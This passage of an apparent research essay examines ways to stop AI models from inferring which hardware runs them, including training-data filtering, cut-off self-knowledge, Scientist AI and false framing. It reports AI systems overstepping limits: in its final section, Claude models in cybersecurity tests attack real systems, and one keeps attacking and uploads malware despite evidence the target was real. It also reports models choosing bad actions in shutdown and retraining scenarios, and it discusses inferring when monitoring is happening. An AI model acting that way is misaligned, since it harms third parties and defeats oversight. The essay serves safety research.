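| Removing text about the developer's own projects from training | Memory of which chips the developer uses | "Some device computes me", inferences from other text, and anything a prompt or tool supplies later | Loss of documents about the developer's own chips, unless the filter can remove single sentences |
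| Removing all text about AI from training | Ready-made descriptions of systems like the model | General knowledge of computers, and any later training or prompt that tells the model it is an AI | Loss of much of the text that explains what accelerators are for |

Leaving deployment details out of prompts hardly hinders a model that designs chips, since the right circuit doesn't depend on where the model runs. A maintenance model, however, needs serial numbers, fault histories and shutdown dates. Its developer can only hide which of these records concern the model's own machine, and the model may be able to work that out from the records. It could match a stored report with the one it is writing, or the time of a logged memory error with an error in its own totals. An operator could delete the reports and make the times less precise, but engineers use exact times to trace faults.

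It might be simpler to run the model in one building and have it maintain the machines in another. The records could then stay complete, because none of them would be about the machine running the model. Two copies could maintain each other's buildings, but this would work less well if the model's objective required its weights to survive, since each copy would then have a reason to protect the machines running the other.

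### What filtering removes, and what it leaves

The other two policies depend on filtering, which means removing documents before a model trains on them. The most thorough public test concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8–9% of the total.

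The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests. They did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when they could not see a list of possible answers. This ignorance largely remained after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested what happened when a model received the missing facts in its prompt. They produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, even though they had never learned the facts.

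The same would probably happen with facts about hardware. If Google removed every document about its own AI projects from Gemini's training text, Gemini might no longer recall that Google runs its models on TPUs, but one sentence in a prompt or one web page found with a search tool would supply the fact again. Filtering the training text therefore helps little unless the developer also controls prompts and tools.

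O'Brien and colleagues made it harder for models to use the abstracts by applying circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity whenever a chosen subject comes up. This still failed against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. The technique has a more basic problem for a model working as a hardware engineer, because it would disrupt the model's thinking about accelerators, which the model needs for its work.

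Filters also vary in how much they remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model's accuracy on harmful questions fell by 33% relative to the chance baseline. The model kept its useful abilities, but it apparently also kept much of the knowledge that the filter was supposed to remove.

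A developer would lose less useful text if it could delete a few words instead of a whole document. For example, it might keep a TPU manual but remove the sentence about which models run on TPUs. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two approaches on medical knowledge. Filtering individual tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. But medicine has a large specialised vocabulary, while the sentence in the TPU manual might contain only common words and a product name, so it could be harder to detect.

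### How far the biology results carry over

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. They do not expect it to work as well for tendencies, such as producing toxic language, that a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Knowledge of which chips a company uses is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so the biology results probably apply to it.

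They apply much less well to the belief "some device computes me". The general knowledge behind this belief is in nearly everything written about computers. No ordinary document states it, because the "me" in a document refers to its author or to a character, so a filter can remove only the facts from which a model might infer it. A hardware engineer needs most of those facts.

A model may also infer a fact that a filter has removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old. The researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per labelled city, giving its distance or direction from other cities at least 2,000 km away. No single statement revealed the labelled city's identity. Yet after training, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and name its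 country and a common food there, without writing out any reasoning.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, though both were unreliable when the hidden fact had a complicated structure. Today's models are presumably much better at inferring hidden facts. If a developer deleted every statement about which chips it uses, a model might still identify the chips from job advertisements for TPU programmers, published code and news about electricity contracts.

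But all the statements about Paris carried the label "City 50337", so the model could link them to the same place. Hints about a company's chips carry the company's name, so they support a conclusion about that company. To reach a conclusion about itself, the model must also believe that this company runs it. A developer could try to hide the company's identity too, but chat models usually learn their own names and makers so that they can answer users who ask.

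In another task, *Connecting the Dots* trained a model on numbers that came from either of two functions, such as subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3, without labelling either function. When asked to list the functions it could compute in the task, the model did better than chance. It had learned something about its own behaviour from examples that never described that behaviour. This is closer to self-knowledge than the Paris result, but the behaviour would be the same on any machine, so the model could not use it to identify its hardware.

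### Training without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran an experiment close to the third policy in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Their filter removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional AI such as HAL 9000, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that mentioned an AI or a robot together with a negative word such as "kills". The filter flagged 9.3% of the main-stage training text.

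One study tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. The models chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, many involving shutdown or retraining. On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. A third model, trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about well-behaved AI, chose it 9% of the time.

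The experiment provides little evidence about self-location, because the prompts identified the models as AIs and the filter had left basic knowledge of AI in place. Tice and colleagues later trained the models as assistants on more than two million example conversations. In Šekrst's tests, OLMo 2 seldom described itself as an AI until its developers had trained it in this way. Removing text about AI from the first stage of training may therefore achieve little if the model learns that it is an AI from a later stage or from the prompt.

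After assistant training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven tests of general ability, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.49. None of these tests covered hardware engineering. The loss would probably be larger there, because writing about accelerators often uses "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers", which were among the terms that most often triggered the filter. The filter would presumably also catch some documents about electrical transformers.

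A model trained on what remained could still learn how to build a fast multiplication circuit. It would have more trouble deciding how many digits the circuit should keep, because that depends on how much rounding error a neural network can tolerate. An engineer could specify the required precision, but would then have to work it out without the model's help.

Tice and colleagues prefer adding good examples over removing bad ones, but they think filtering could still be important in some cases. For example, detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. That inference is a kind of self-location, though it concerns the model's circumstances rather than its hardware.

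Some developers have gone further and trained models on text from before digital computers existed. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on text from before 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, trained only on text from before 1930. If the filtering worked, neither model has read that programs run on electronic devices, so neither has the knowledge needed to infer "some device computes me", but they also couldn't design an accelerator.

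Keeping later knowledge out of these models took great care. Talkie's developers used older software to read scanned pages, because modern AI-based readers can insert present-day facts into old text. Luo and colleagues had to restrict the answers in TypewriterLM's later training to words found in historical documents. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. Telling a model to ignore the fact that it is an AI might fail in the same way.

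None of these filtering experiments tested whether a model could work out what was computing it. Research on whether situational awareness can be prevented is still in its early stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February.

### Cutting off self-knowledge by design

In the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes suggested a way to prevent self-location without restricting what a system reads. He argued that a system can learn to influence the world through its outputs only if it has self-knowledge, such as "I wrote '0' into register X", and knows what happened as a result, for example that programmers read the register and changed their behaviour.

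Cleaning the data is meant to remove knowledge of the results. Byrnes agreed with a commenter that this would be very hard, and proposed cutting off self-knowledge instead. He thought of this as a problem in designing secure hardware and software. A designer might label some of a program's variables as part of its world model and others as self-knowledge, then prevent the two from mixing. The designer might even be able to prove mathematically that they never mix.

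Byrnes wanted a system that would not connect its own activity with events in the world "even if such connections are blatant". This approach would suit hardware engineering if it worked, because the system could read everything about accelerators, its developer and even its own data centre.

The commenter's doubts about cleaning data came partly from working at a company that removed personal details from its user data. The result met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people on average. Maintenance records could be as revealing. If they left a model with three candidates out of 98,304 accelerators, they would have supplied 15 of the 16.6 bits it needed.

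The commenter also argued that it seems impossible, even in theory, to give a system embedded in the world only information it has not influenced. A model that designs chips may later read test results for those chips, and a language model reads each sentence it has written before it writes the next.

This objection is strong against any plan that depends on perfectly clean data, but weaker against Byrnes's plan, which allows traces of the system in the data as long as the system doesn't recognise them as its own. Even so, training could reward the system for recognising itself in any of those traces, and the design would have to prevent this throughout training.

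It is also unclear how to apply the plan to a neural network, which has no variables that a designer could label as self-knowledge in advance. The closest attempt may be Li and colleagues' edit, which stopped models recognising their own messages. But they made the edit only after training, and it concerned who wrote a text, so a model might still learn about its device in some other way.

### Scientist AI

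In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI that resembles Byrnes's oracle. Its world model generates theories to explain a body of data, and its inference machine estimates the probability of a given answer to a question. They describe the system as having "no built-in situational awareness" and no lasting goals. It learns from a fixed set of data, so nothing in training rewards it for affecting the world. It also keeps no record of its interactions with the world from one question to the next.

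As a further precaution, users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else. Byrnes similarly suggested asking how a group with no access to AI oracles might cure Alzheimer's disease. An engineer could ask how often a cut-off circuit would fail in a world without AI systems. General wording like this seems safer than "a world without you", because a system would have to identify itself to imagine its own absence.

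Scientist AI would also treat first-person text differently than a language model does. Bengio and colleagues want it to distinguish whether someone wrote a sentence from whether the sentence is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper from Bengio's group, applies this distinction to goals. When the system reads that somebody wants something, it should treat this as evidence about the writer and not adopt the goal. If the method worked equally well for statements about hardware, the system would treat "I run on an H100" as evidence about the writer and would not take "I" to mean itself.

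The phrase "no built-in" leaves open the possibility of a Scientist AI gaining situational awareness in use. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. They add that giving it new observations could enable situational awareness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise does not rule out using its predictor inside an agent.

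This limits what the design can offer hardware engineering. It works well for a single question about whether a circuit will work. But in a project that lasts months, the results of each simulation have to shape the next question, so somebody must keep giving the system new observations. A human engineer could choose what to pass on, but that would be slow, and the engineer would face the same data-cleaning problem that Byrnes hoped to avoid.

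### Giving a model false details

A developer might also tell a model something false, such as that the data centre it maintains is a simulation. The model may believe this despite good evidence against it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real.

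In one test, Anthropic took the tool outputs Claude Mythos 5 had received during an incident and showed them one at a time, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but its instructions and task seem to have outweighed that evidence during the incident.

Anthropic cautions that a model's statements about its beliefs may not reflect what it believes. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued its attack even when researchers edited the evidence to make it more obvious that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its determination to finish the task may have mattered as much as any false belief. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

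The false description did not make the models safe, whatever they believed. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation, and 15 real systems installed the software. A maintenance model that thought its data centre was simulated might shut down a rack that people were relying on. Withholding details at least avoids introducing such an error, though a model with no information may still guess wrong, for example by mistaking the laptop that runs its commands for the machine that runs the model.
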